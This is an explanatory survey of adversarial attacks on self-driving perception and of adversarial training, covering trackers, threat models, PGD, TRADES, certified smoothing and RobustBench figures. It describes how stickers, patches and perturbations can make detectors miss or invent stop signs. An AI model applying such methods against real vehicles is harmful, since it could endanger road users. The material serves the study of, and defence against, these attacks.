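# Adversarial training and attacks on self-driving perception: what laboratory results say about cars on the road

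## Perception in self-driving cars and the vocabulary of attacks

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models harder to mislead. A developer generates adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong, and trains the model on them with their correct labels. Because the model changes as it learns, the developer has to keep generating new examples against its latest version. The US standards institute NIST (2025) counts the method among the most promising defences against adversarial examples, and lists reduced accuracy among its drawbacks.

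Self-driving cars are the usual example of why adversarial attacks matter. Their software relies on neural networks to find signs, vehicles and people in sensor data, and anyone can put a sticker on a sign. Much of the research measures one network's errors on single images, but people on the road care about what the car does, and an attack that fools a detector may not change that. A defence may also do well in its inventors' tests but fail against an attacker who has studied it.

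### One stop sign, from camera to brakes

A car whose driving software is divided into separate modules approaches a stop sign at 30 mph. Its camera records perhaps 30 frames a second, each a grid of pixels, with numbers for the red, green and blue in each pixel. An object detector, a neural network such as YOLO or Faster R-CNN, turns a frame into a list of boxes, each with a label ("stop sign") and a confidence score. The sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so at 40 metres it is a quarter as wide as at 10.

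The list of boxes goes to a tracker, which joins detections from successive frames into one object with a position and a velocity. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe the common method in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. For each object, a Kalman filter, an algorithm that alternates between prediction and correction, estimates where the box should be in the next frame. The tracker matches new boxes to these estimates by their overlap, then updates the estimates. To keep stray errors out, it creates an object only after H successive frames with a detection and deletes it only after R successive frames without one. Jia and colleagues use the recommended values for a system running at 30 frames per second, H = 6 and R = 60, or a fifth of a second and two seconds. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) give much lower values in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous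 Driving?*, with H = 4 and R = 6 for Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving software, and H = 3 and R = 5 for another system, Autoware.AI.

The planner then combines the tracked objects with forecasts of how other road users will move and with the car's own position, and computes a path and a speed. For a tracked stop sign, it plans a speed that falls to zero at the stop line. A controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. From 30 mph, that is about 15 metres at 6 m/s² (hard braking) and about 26 metres at a gentler 3.4 m/s². If the car first detects the sign inside the shorter distance, it cannot stop in time even at the harder rate.

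### Sensors and fusion

Cameras are cheap and capture colour and text, but they perform poorly in low light. LiDAR emits infrared laser pulses and uses their reflections to build a three-dimensional point cloud with precise distances. Radar emits radio waves and measures distance, direction and, through the Doppler shift, speed. It still works in fog and rain but has a lower resolution than the other two.

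Fusion combines these measurements. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of attacks on perception by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), distinguishes two designs. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data before the software extracts features, for instance by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image. Late fusion runs a detector for each sensor and then matches the results, treating a camera box and a LiDAR box as the same object if they overlap by more than a set amount. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a late-fusion system with independent detections from cameras, LiDARs and radars.

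Deceiving several sensors at once is harder than deceiving one, but Khan and colleagues point out that an attacker can also target the rule that reconciles conflicting sensors. Fusion also helps less with a stop sign than with a pedestrian or a truck, because LiDAR and radar can confirm that a plate stands by the road but contribute little to reading it. A stored map can supply some of the missing information. The LiDAR-centred system in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) handles traffic signals by linking them to stop lines on a map.

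### Who drives, and how the software is divided

The engineering standard SAE J3016 ranks automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain these levels in *SoK*, an earlier survey of attacks on the AI in automated vehicles. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the software steers, controls the speed, or does both, and a human must watch the road and be ready to take over. Driverless operation, with no human responsible at the wheel, begins at Level 4, which includes robotaxis and confines the vehicle to certain places and conditions. Level 3 fits neither category well, because the driver may look away but must take over on request.

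The same attack can have different consequences at different levels of automation. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) classifies sign recognition in cars now on sale as driver assistance. If the system only displays the sign, a successful attack removes a symbol from the dashboard, but the driver can still see the real sign. A vehicle that acts on the result by itself has no driver to notice the error.

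The system that processed the stop sign above is modular, so engineers can inspect each module's output and write safety rules between modules. An end-to-end system instead uses a single network that maps sensor data directly to control commands. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists Openpilot, a driver-assistance system in everyday use, among the end-to-end designs. Such a network does not have to output bounding boxes, so researchers often measure an attack on it by the steering error it causes.

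### Adversarial examples

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda". After the researchers added a pattern too faint for people to notice, the label changed to "gibbon". *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview written for radiologists, reprints the pictures with the classifier's confidence scores, 57.7% for "panda" and 99.3% for "gibbon".

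The recipe is short. For every number in the image, the researchers computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error, and then moved it by a fixed small step ε in that direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

Here η is the added pattern, J is the error that training tries to reduce, and ∇ₓ J is its gradient with respect to the image x. The step ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the large effect as the sum of many small changes. If a model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and sums the products, the pattern can shift the sum by εmn. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is about 150,000.

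### Threat models

A claim about an attack or a defence means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say which experiment would refute the claim. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that success rates obtained under different threat models are not comparable.

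An attacker may want any error at all or a particular one, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Object detectors allow two more kinds of attack, which *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) already called hiding and appearing attacks. A hiding attack prevents the detector from outputting a box for a real object, for instance with a patch on a stop sign or a pedestrian's shirt. An appearing attack makes the system report an object that is not there. For instance, the detector might label a poster on an open road as a stop sign, and sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds the sensible condition that people must not mistake the object for the target sign. A convincing replica of a stop sign misleads drivers as well as software, so it is a forgery rather than an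 adversarial example.

Carlini and colleagues remark that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. They also argue that attacks are worth running without an adversary in mind, because a deliberate search for the worst case may find a fault that random testing would probably miss. If a fault occurs once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it.

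The perturbation budget ε caps how much an attacker can change each pixel. With ε = 8/255, no colour value may change by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers report clean accuracy, the share of inputs a model classifies correctly without an attack, alongside robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

Someone with a printer faces other limits. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern confined to one region of the scene, and within that region the attacker may choose any colours. *DetectorGuard* (2021) writes the altered image as

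x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where p is the content of the patch, the mask m equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch may lie on the object, near it or far away, provided that a person can still recognise the object. Robustness to small changes everywhere therefore does not imply robustness to a large change in one place. Carlini and colleagues accept this, but hold that a model which fails against the small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. For roads that inference is less secure, because an attacker there must find a failure that survives printing, distance and weather.

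**Attacker access.** An attacker needs access to the car's computer to change pixels directly. Most attacks in the driving literature work from outside the computer, using stickers, posters and oddly shaped objects, or lasers and radio signals aimed at a sensor.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, like a researcher who downloads an open detector and computes the best patch from its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals, but might vary a sticker and watch how a car's display responds. A transfer attack is a black-box attack built on a substitute model and then used on the target. In driving, the attacker optimises a patch against a public detector and sticks it on a sign in front of a production car, whose software is closed. Wang and colleagues, in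 their 2024 paper on sign recognition, consider this the most realistic threat to commercial systems.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat. If a manufacturer blurs every camera frame to wash out fine adversarial patterns, an adaptive attacker includes the blur in the calculation and prints a pattern of broad shapes that survive it. Access to the model's weights does not by itself make an attack adaptive, because a researcher with full access can still run a standard attack with default settings. Carlini and colleagues put adaptive attacks at the centre of any evaluation, following the principle from cryptography that a defender should not rely on keeping the method secret. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) applies the same standard, stating that a test of one fixed perturbation against one fixed defence cannot support a claim about attackers who know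 the defence.

### From a wrong frame to a wrong manoeuvre

An attack succeeds at the component level if it makes one model, such as the object detector, err on single frames, and at the system level if it changes what the whole car does or shows, such as making it run a stop sign. The tracker alone can keep a component-level success from becoming a system-level one. At 30 mph and 30 frames a second, the car covers about 45 centimetres per frame, so one missed frame has almost no effect. If the tracker already holds the sign and deletes it only after R = 60 consecutive missed frames, the attack must suppress every detection over nearly 27 metres of road.

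An attack's chance of success depends heavily on the tracker's settings. Suppose an attack makes the detector miss a tracked sign in 90% of frames, with each frame independent of the others. The chance that a given run of 60 frames contains no detection is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. For a run of 6 frames, Apollo's threshold, it is 53%. These figures are only a guide, because neighbouring frames look alike and real misses therefore cluster. An attack that works from the moment the sign comes into view has an easier task, because it only has to prevent H detections in a row to stop the tracker from ever creating a track for the sign.

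An error may also do no harm if the object is still too far away to matter, if another sensor or a map supplies the missing information, or if a supervising driver brakes. Errors can also grow as they pass between modules. Jia and colleagues describe how a false box, placed slightly to one side of a real car, can give the tracker a wrong velocity that persists after the detector has recovered. Khan and colleagues stress such cascades, since each module relies on the output of the one before, while Shen and colleagues stress the later modules' tolerance of errors. Both outcomes are possible in the same architecture, and only a test of the whole system can show which one a given attack produces. Closed-loop tests are the most informative because the car's reactions change what its sensors record next. For example, a car that slows down early captures more frames of a sign and has more chances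 to detect it.

### Kinds of evidence

Studies of these questions differ in design, and each design supports a different sort of conclusion.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | What a training method can guarantee under stated assumptions | Whether real networks and roads meet the assumptions |
| Benchmark | How accurate a model is on a fixed set of images, with and without a stated attack | How it fares against other attacks |
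| Re-tested defence | Whether a published defence survives an attacker who knows it | Whether a survivor will withstand the next attack |
| Physical experiment | Whether an attack works after printing, at real distances and angles and in real light | Whether a car would have acted on the error |
| Closed-loop test | Whether the attack changes the driving of a whole system, simulated or real | Whether cars with other sensors and settings would react alike |
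| Production car | Whether an attack works on a product that people can buy | Why it works or fails, since the software is closed |
| Road record | Which failures people have reported from traffic | Attacks that nobody recognised or reported |
| Documents on practice | What companies and regulators say they do or require | Whether they do it, and whether it helps |

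## What theory says adversarial training can and cannot do

### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, and most later work starts from it:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and y is its correct label. D is the distribution of such pairs, and E is the average over it; in practice developers average over their training images. θ is the network's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. The attacker adds δ to the input, and S is the set of changes the threat model allows. With a perturbation budget ε, S contains every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. Researchers call this limit on the largest single change an ℓ∞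 bound.

The inner maximization finds the allowed change that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimization searches for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed change. Ordinary training is the special case in which S contains only δ = 0.

If the loss on an image is small at the worst δ in S, it is small at every δ in S, and no allowed attack on that image can succeed. This guarantee depends on finding the maximum loss over S, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Training therefore uses an approximation, so the guarantee no longer holds.

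### One training step

Mądry and colleagues approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). On the input it is really an ascent, since each step raises the loss:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The one-step method used to make the panda picture changes every pixel value by the full ε at once. PGD takes K smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step takes a value outside the budget, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest allowed value.

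For CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. A pixel value of 120 may therefore range from 112 to 128. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 117. If the gradient stays positive, the first five steps raise the value to 127. The sixth would raise it to 129, but the projection sets it to 128, and the seventh leaves it there. All 3,072 values in the image change at the same time, each moving up or down according to its own gradient.

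Then the weights move to lower the loss on the altered image:

θ ← θ − β · ∇_θ L(θ, xᴷ, y)

where β is the learning rate. It is not obvious that this step reduces the worst-case loss, because new weights may have a different worst δ. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that the step does point downhill if the loss is smooth and the maximum exact. Neither condition holds for the networks in question. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on their experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

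Adversarial training with K attack steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or eight times as much for K = 7 and eleven times for K = 10. An ordinary training step needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its gradient, and each attack step adds another pass of each kind. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, likewise describe adversarial training as typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, though they point to newer algorithms that remove most of the extra computation.

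Training with a single attack step takes less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that when larger perturbations are allowed, a network overfits to one-step examples and gains no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large enough. The small networks they trained against PGD ended up assigning every image to the same class.

How close PGD comes to the true maximum loss has to be judged by experiment. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjecture that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients alone, but they accept that isolated points with higher loss may exist. PGD still works as an attack. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used it on public image encoders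 and found that the altered images also misled commercial vision-language models.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier the inner maximum has an exact solution. The classifier computes a score w·x + b and predicts +1 or −1 by its sign. Its margin on an example is m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. The one-step recipe is the strongest possible attack here, and its many small changes lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

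m_adv = m − ε · Σ|wᵢ|

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If a linear model's weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, their absolute values sum to 30.72, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 per input can reduce the margin by about 0.96. In logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, that is enough to flip every image that the model classifies with less than about 72% confidence.

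Random noise of the same size shifts the margin much less. If every weight is 0.01 in size and each input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the margin typically shifts by about 0.017. Training on noisy images is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of one-step adversarial examples. Two networks, each trained with a different kind of random noise, misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. An adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9%.

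Logistic regression normally minimises log(1 + e^(−m)), averaged over the examples. The adversarial version minimises

log(1 + e^(ε·Σ|wᵢ| − m))

so a weight now has to earn its place. A larger wᵢ may raise the margin on typical images, but it also raises the attacker's share by ε. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule. An input keeps a non-zero weight only if its average value differs between the two classes by at least 2ε, where badly classified images count for more in the average. The attacker can close any smaller gap by moving each class ε towards the other. Adversarial training thus discards inputs with only a weak connection to the label and relies on the rest.

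The sum of absolute weights also appears in L1 weight decay, an older technique that adds it to the loss as a penalty. In adversarial training the sum is inside the loss, so it has little effect on examples that already have a large margin, whereas weight decay keeps shrinking the weights whatever the margin. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training on MNIST with ε = 0.25, but a weight-decay coefficient of just 0.0025 left their network with more than 5% error on its training data. Weight decay does provide some robustness. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018), models that classified 3s and 7s with about 4% clean error had error rates under the one-step attack of 43% with L1 decay and 64% with the squared version, L2.

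### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Discarding weak inputs lowers accuracy if many of them together carry useful information. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial problem in which no classifier can avoid this loss. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

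With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, more often than the strong feature does. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of this average to −0.03y, and its sign is then right about 0.1% of the time.

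A more sophisticated classifier would not help, because an attacked example whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like a natural example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Natural examples of that sort make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them, so it must follow the weak features on at least four-fifths. It then does the same on at least four-fifths of the attacked examples that look like them, where the weak features are misleading. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, a clean accuracy of 1 − δ limits robust accuracy to δ·p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the strong feature is correct.

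A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% for both clean and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear model under similar settings, adversarial training produces this classifier, while ordinary training produces one with over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. More data would not remove the conflict between clean and robust accuracy, since the proof holds even when the classifier has full knowledge of the distribution.

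Zhang and colleagues turned the trade-off into a training method. They split robust error into natural error, the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong, and boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

min_f E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_x′ L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, x′ ranges over all inputs within ε of x, and the term penalises any difference between the model's outputs for x and for x′. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes this difference as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities diverge. The label y does not appear in the second term, so developers can apply it to unlabelled images as well. The factor 1/λ sets how much robustness counts. Zhang and colleagues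 varied it on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, about 8/255:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

On MNIST the same change in 1/λ cost only a quarter of a percentage point of clean accuracy, probably because the task is easier.

Accuracy in the bottom row is 9.6 points lower than in the top row on clean images and 24.1 points higher on attacked ones. If all errors counted equally, this trade would be worthwhile only if attackers had altered more than about 28% of the images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, likewise note that self-driving cars will mostly encounter regular street signs and rarely adversarial ones, so a designer may be tempted to forgo robustness altogether. Counting errors equally understates the case for robustness, however,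 because an attacker can choose when an error is most dangerous.

Theorists have continued to find such trade-offs in specific models. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even with unlimited data, except in a special case of the model. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves that adding hard examples to the training set raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

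### Objections to the trade-off

All of these proofs concern distributions that the researchers chose. To test whether real images behave the same way, Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes, which is the largest difference in any one pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. The ratio is about three for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 36 for a subset of ImageNet, once a few duplicate and very noisy pictures are left out.

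If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An attacker who moves an image by less than r cannot bring it nearer to another class than to its own. This argument does not apply to the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, because its classes overlap and the attacker can move an input by at least the gap between the class averages.

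However, the proof requires knowledge of every possible member of each class, and a developer has only a sample. It shows that a good classifier exists, but not that training can find it. Yang and colleagues attribute the observed trade-off to training methods that generalise badly. Their evidence comes from adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% without reducing clean accuracy. With plain adversarial training, it improved clean accuracy but left robust accuracy about the same.

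Preetum Nakkiran raised a different objection, that robustness conflicts with simplicity rather than with accuracy, so a classifier may lose accuracy only because it is not flexible enough. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, support this view with a theorem about two-class classifiers of unlimited flexibility. They show that when the perturbation budget ε is small, the decision boundary of the most robust classifier lies close to that of the most accurate one. The distance between them is at most proportional to ε if the accurate boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners.

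This is a statement about geometry, and the resulting loss of accuracy depends on how many images lie near the boundary. For a finite sample, the proof by Morris and colleagues also requires a number of examples that grows like (1/ε) raised to at least 1.5 times the dimension. For ε = 0.1 and ten input dimensions, that is at least on the order of 10¹⁵ examples. The theorem does not refute the result of Tsipras and colleagues, which holds for every classifier, however flexible, but assumes a budget that is large relative to the gap between the classes.

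Whether accuracy and robustness trade off therefore depends on how far apart the classes are relative to the perturbation budget, and on whether the developer has enough data to exploit that distance. Clean, centred benchmark images are a favourable case. Images of two different speed-limit signs may be much closer together when the signs are distant and each fills only a dozen pixels. Yang and colleagues warn that curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security.

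### More data, and overfitting

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) calculated how much more data a classifier can need to be robust. Their main model has two classes, whose examples are scattered around opposite centres, θ and −θ, in d dimensions. The entries of θ are around 1 in size, and the noise in each dimension has a standard deviation of order d^(1/4), so when d is large the noise is much larger than the entries of θ.

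One labelled example is enough for a clean error below 1%. The developer multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weight vector. Each weight is then mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier sums thousands of terms. It does not cancel under attack, because the attack subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise makes almost all of these larger. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to about d^(1/4)/√n. The attack stops being effective once ε times this noise is small compared with 1, so n must exceed roughly ε²√d.

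Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do better on this problem by more than roughly a factor of log d. For a fixed ε, an image with four times as many pixels needs about twice as many training examples.

The result depends on the kind of data. In their other model, every input is either +1 or −1, much as the pixels in MNIST are nearly all black or white. A classifier can round each input to the closer of the two values, which erases a small perturbation, and one example is again enough. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence for camera images, whose pixels also take the values in between. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 47% on test images, about 50 points lower than on its training images. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that the dataset is too small.

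Longer training makes this gap worse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, just after the first cut in the learning rate, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on the training images kept falling. On ImageNet, at ε = 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Networks trained without adversarial examples seldom lose test accuracy this way, and developers usually train them for as long as is practical.

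This robust overfitting also casts doubt on comparisons between methods. Researchers regarded TRADES, with a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, as a clear advance on plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues reached 56.8% with plain PGD training by stopping at the best moment. When they let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy also fell by more than six percentage points. They used the test set to choose when to stop, which makes the peak figures somewhat too high, but the TRADES result was selected the same way. No other remedy they tried on its own was significantly better than early stopping, though combining early stopping with extra unlabelled data sometimes was.

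Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, prove an upper bound on the gap between training and test performance. The bound grows with the size of the perturbation the attacker is allowed and with the number of training steps, but this does not prove that the gap itself must grow. The result covers convex losses, such as that of logistic regression, and training spread over several cooperating machines. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) analyses a two-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind many current vision models. If the signal in the data is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbation, the network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still have a small error on new data under attack. This no longer holds beyond a certain perturbation size.

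### Certified robustness

Adversarial training is an empirical defence, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, notes that empirical robustness can fail under a stronger attack. PGD may find no adversarial example for an image even when one exists. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated distance alters the prediction. The same work describes such certificates as rigorous but often conservative.

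The certification method that first worked at the scale of ImageNet is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a new one, g. To classify x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. Suppose f returns the top class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same class for every input within the radius

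R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 1.16. With 0.8 and 0.2 it is 0.42.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that f could be, given these probabilities. That classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change, and R is the distance at which its majority vote would switch. Nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about f.

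The guarantee is that g's prediction stays constant within R, an ℓ2 distance (the square root of the sum of all squared changes). It does not cover f or ensure that the prediction is correct. Because the probabilities can only be estimated by sampling, the certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) puts the number of noisy copies needed to certify a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence at about 100,000. Certifying every frame from a camera at 30 frames per second would therefore take about three million runs of the network every second.

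On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct predictions within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images, using a classifier with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12% of images, using a classifier with 44% clean accuracy. These radii are small. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255, or one pixel by all 255. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8 steps produces an ℓ2 distance of about 12, four times the 3.0 radius.

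### Attacks outside the set

Adversarial training and certification both require someone to specify the set of allowed changes in advance. Mądry and colleagues chose the ℓ∞ set and left fuller notions of similarity to later research. Tsipras and colleagues say that the right set depends on the application. Yang and colleagues say that limits of this kind cover only a small part of the possible attacks.

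Robustness to one set of changes carries over only partly to others. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein trained networks solely against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, then tested them against other attacks. One network, ConvNeXt-T, classified 72.4% of clean images correctly, 48.6% under the attack it was trained against, 38.0% under an ℓ2 attack, and 14.9% under an ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of all changes and so lets the attacker concentrate them on a few pixels. A different design for the network's first layers raised accuracy under the ℓ1 attack to 24.5%, still about half the accuracy under the original attack.

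A patch concentrates the change even more. In the linear example, a change of 8/255 everywhere lowered the margin by 0.96. An attacker could instead paint a square of 10 by 10 pixels, less than a tenth of a mid-grey picture, in any colours. The square contains 300 inputs, each of which can move by half the brightness range, so the margin falls by 300 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.5, more than it did with the faint pattern over the whole picture.

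The min-max objective allows other choices of S. A developer can include patches in S and train against them, and some defences certify robustness to patches up to a given size. The maximum must then range over positions, shapes and colours, and the result still holds only for that set. Drivers see shadows on signs every day, but a shadow that darkens the white part of a sign from 230 to 140 changes those pixels by 90, far more than a budget of 8 allows. A laser that adds false points to a LiDAR scan changes no camera pixels, so no value of ε for the camera image covers it.

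## What adversarial training achieves on benchmarks

The robustness of adversarially trained networks on real images has to be measured, and most of the measurements come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers. On its most popular dataset, the best adversarially trained network classifies almost 74% of attacked images correctly, while an ordinary network gets them all wrong.

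### The test protocol

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses a white-box setting. The perturbation budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the budget is 4/255. Croce and colleagues took these budgets from earlier researchers, who chose them so that no allowed change would alter an image's true label.

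The attacks come from AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and tries to raise the usual training loss.
2. The same search with a different loss, based on the gap between the network's outputs for the correct class and for its rivals. Rescaling all the outputs does not change this loss.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that turns the prediction into a chosen wrong class.
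4. Square Attack, which alters randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the alterations that help. It does not need gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and counts an image as correct only if all four fail. It has no settings to tune, so nobody can weaken it by tuning it badly. Developers' own tests tend to be weaker. TRADES, for example, has a published score of 56.6% but scores 53.1% under AutoAttack.

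The choice of attack can inflate a defense's measured gain. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a small module that rescales a network's internal signals. On CIFAR-10, the module raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 47.5% to 57.0% under 100-step PGD, but only from 44.3% to 47.3% under AutoAttack.

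Even four attacks can miss an adversarial example, so an AutoAttack score is only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude three kinds of model that tend to make standard attacks fail without being more robust: models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard ranks each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

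The leaderboard tests each model under the threat model its developers trained it for, so a high score shows resistance to a kind of change the developers knew about in advance.

### Progress on CIFAR-10

The table tracks the record on CIFAR-10 up to April 2026, using figures from RobustBench. The first number in a WideResNet's name is its depth in layers, and the second is its width.

| Model | Network | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
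|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | none | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Leader in October 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Leader in 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Leader in April 2026 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

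The current leader comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Progress has since stalled. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the leaderboard's most recent model was from 2024. Researchers still publish improvements, such as the module by Gonçalves and colleagues, but they often test them on small networks, which score far below the record.

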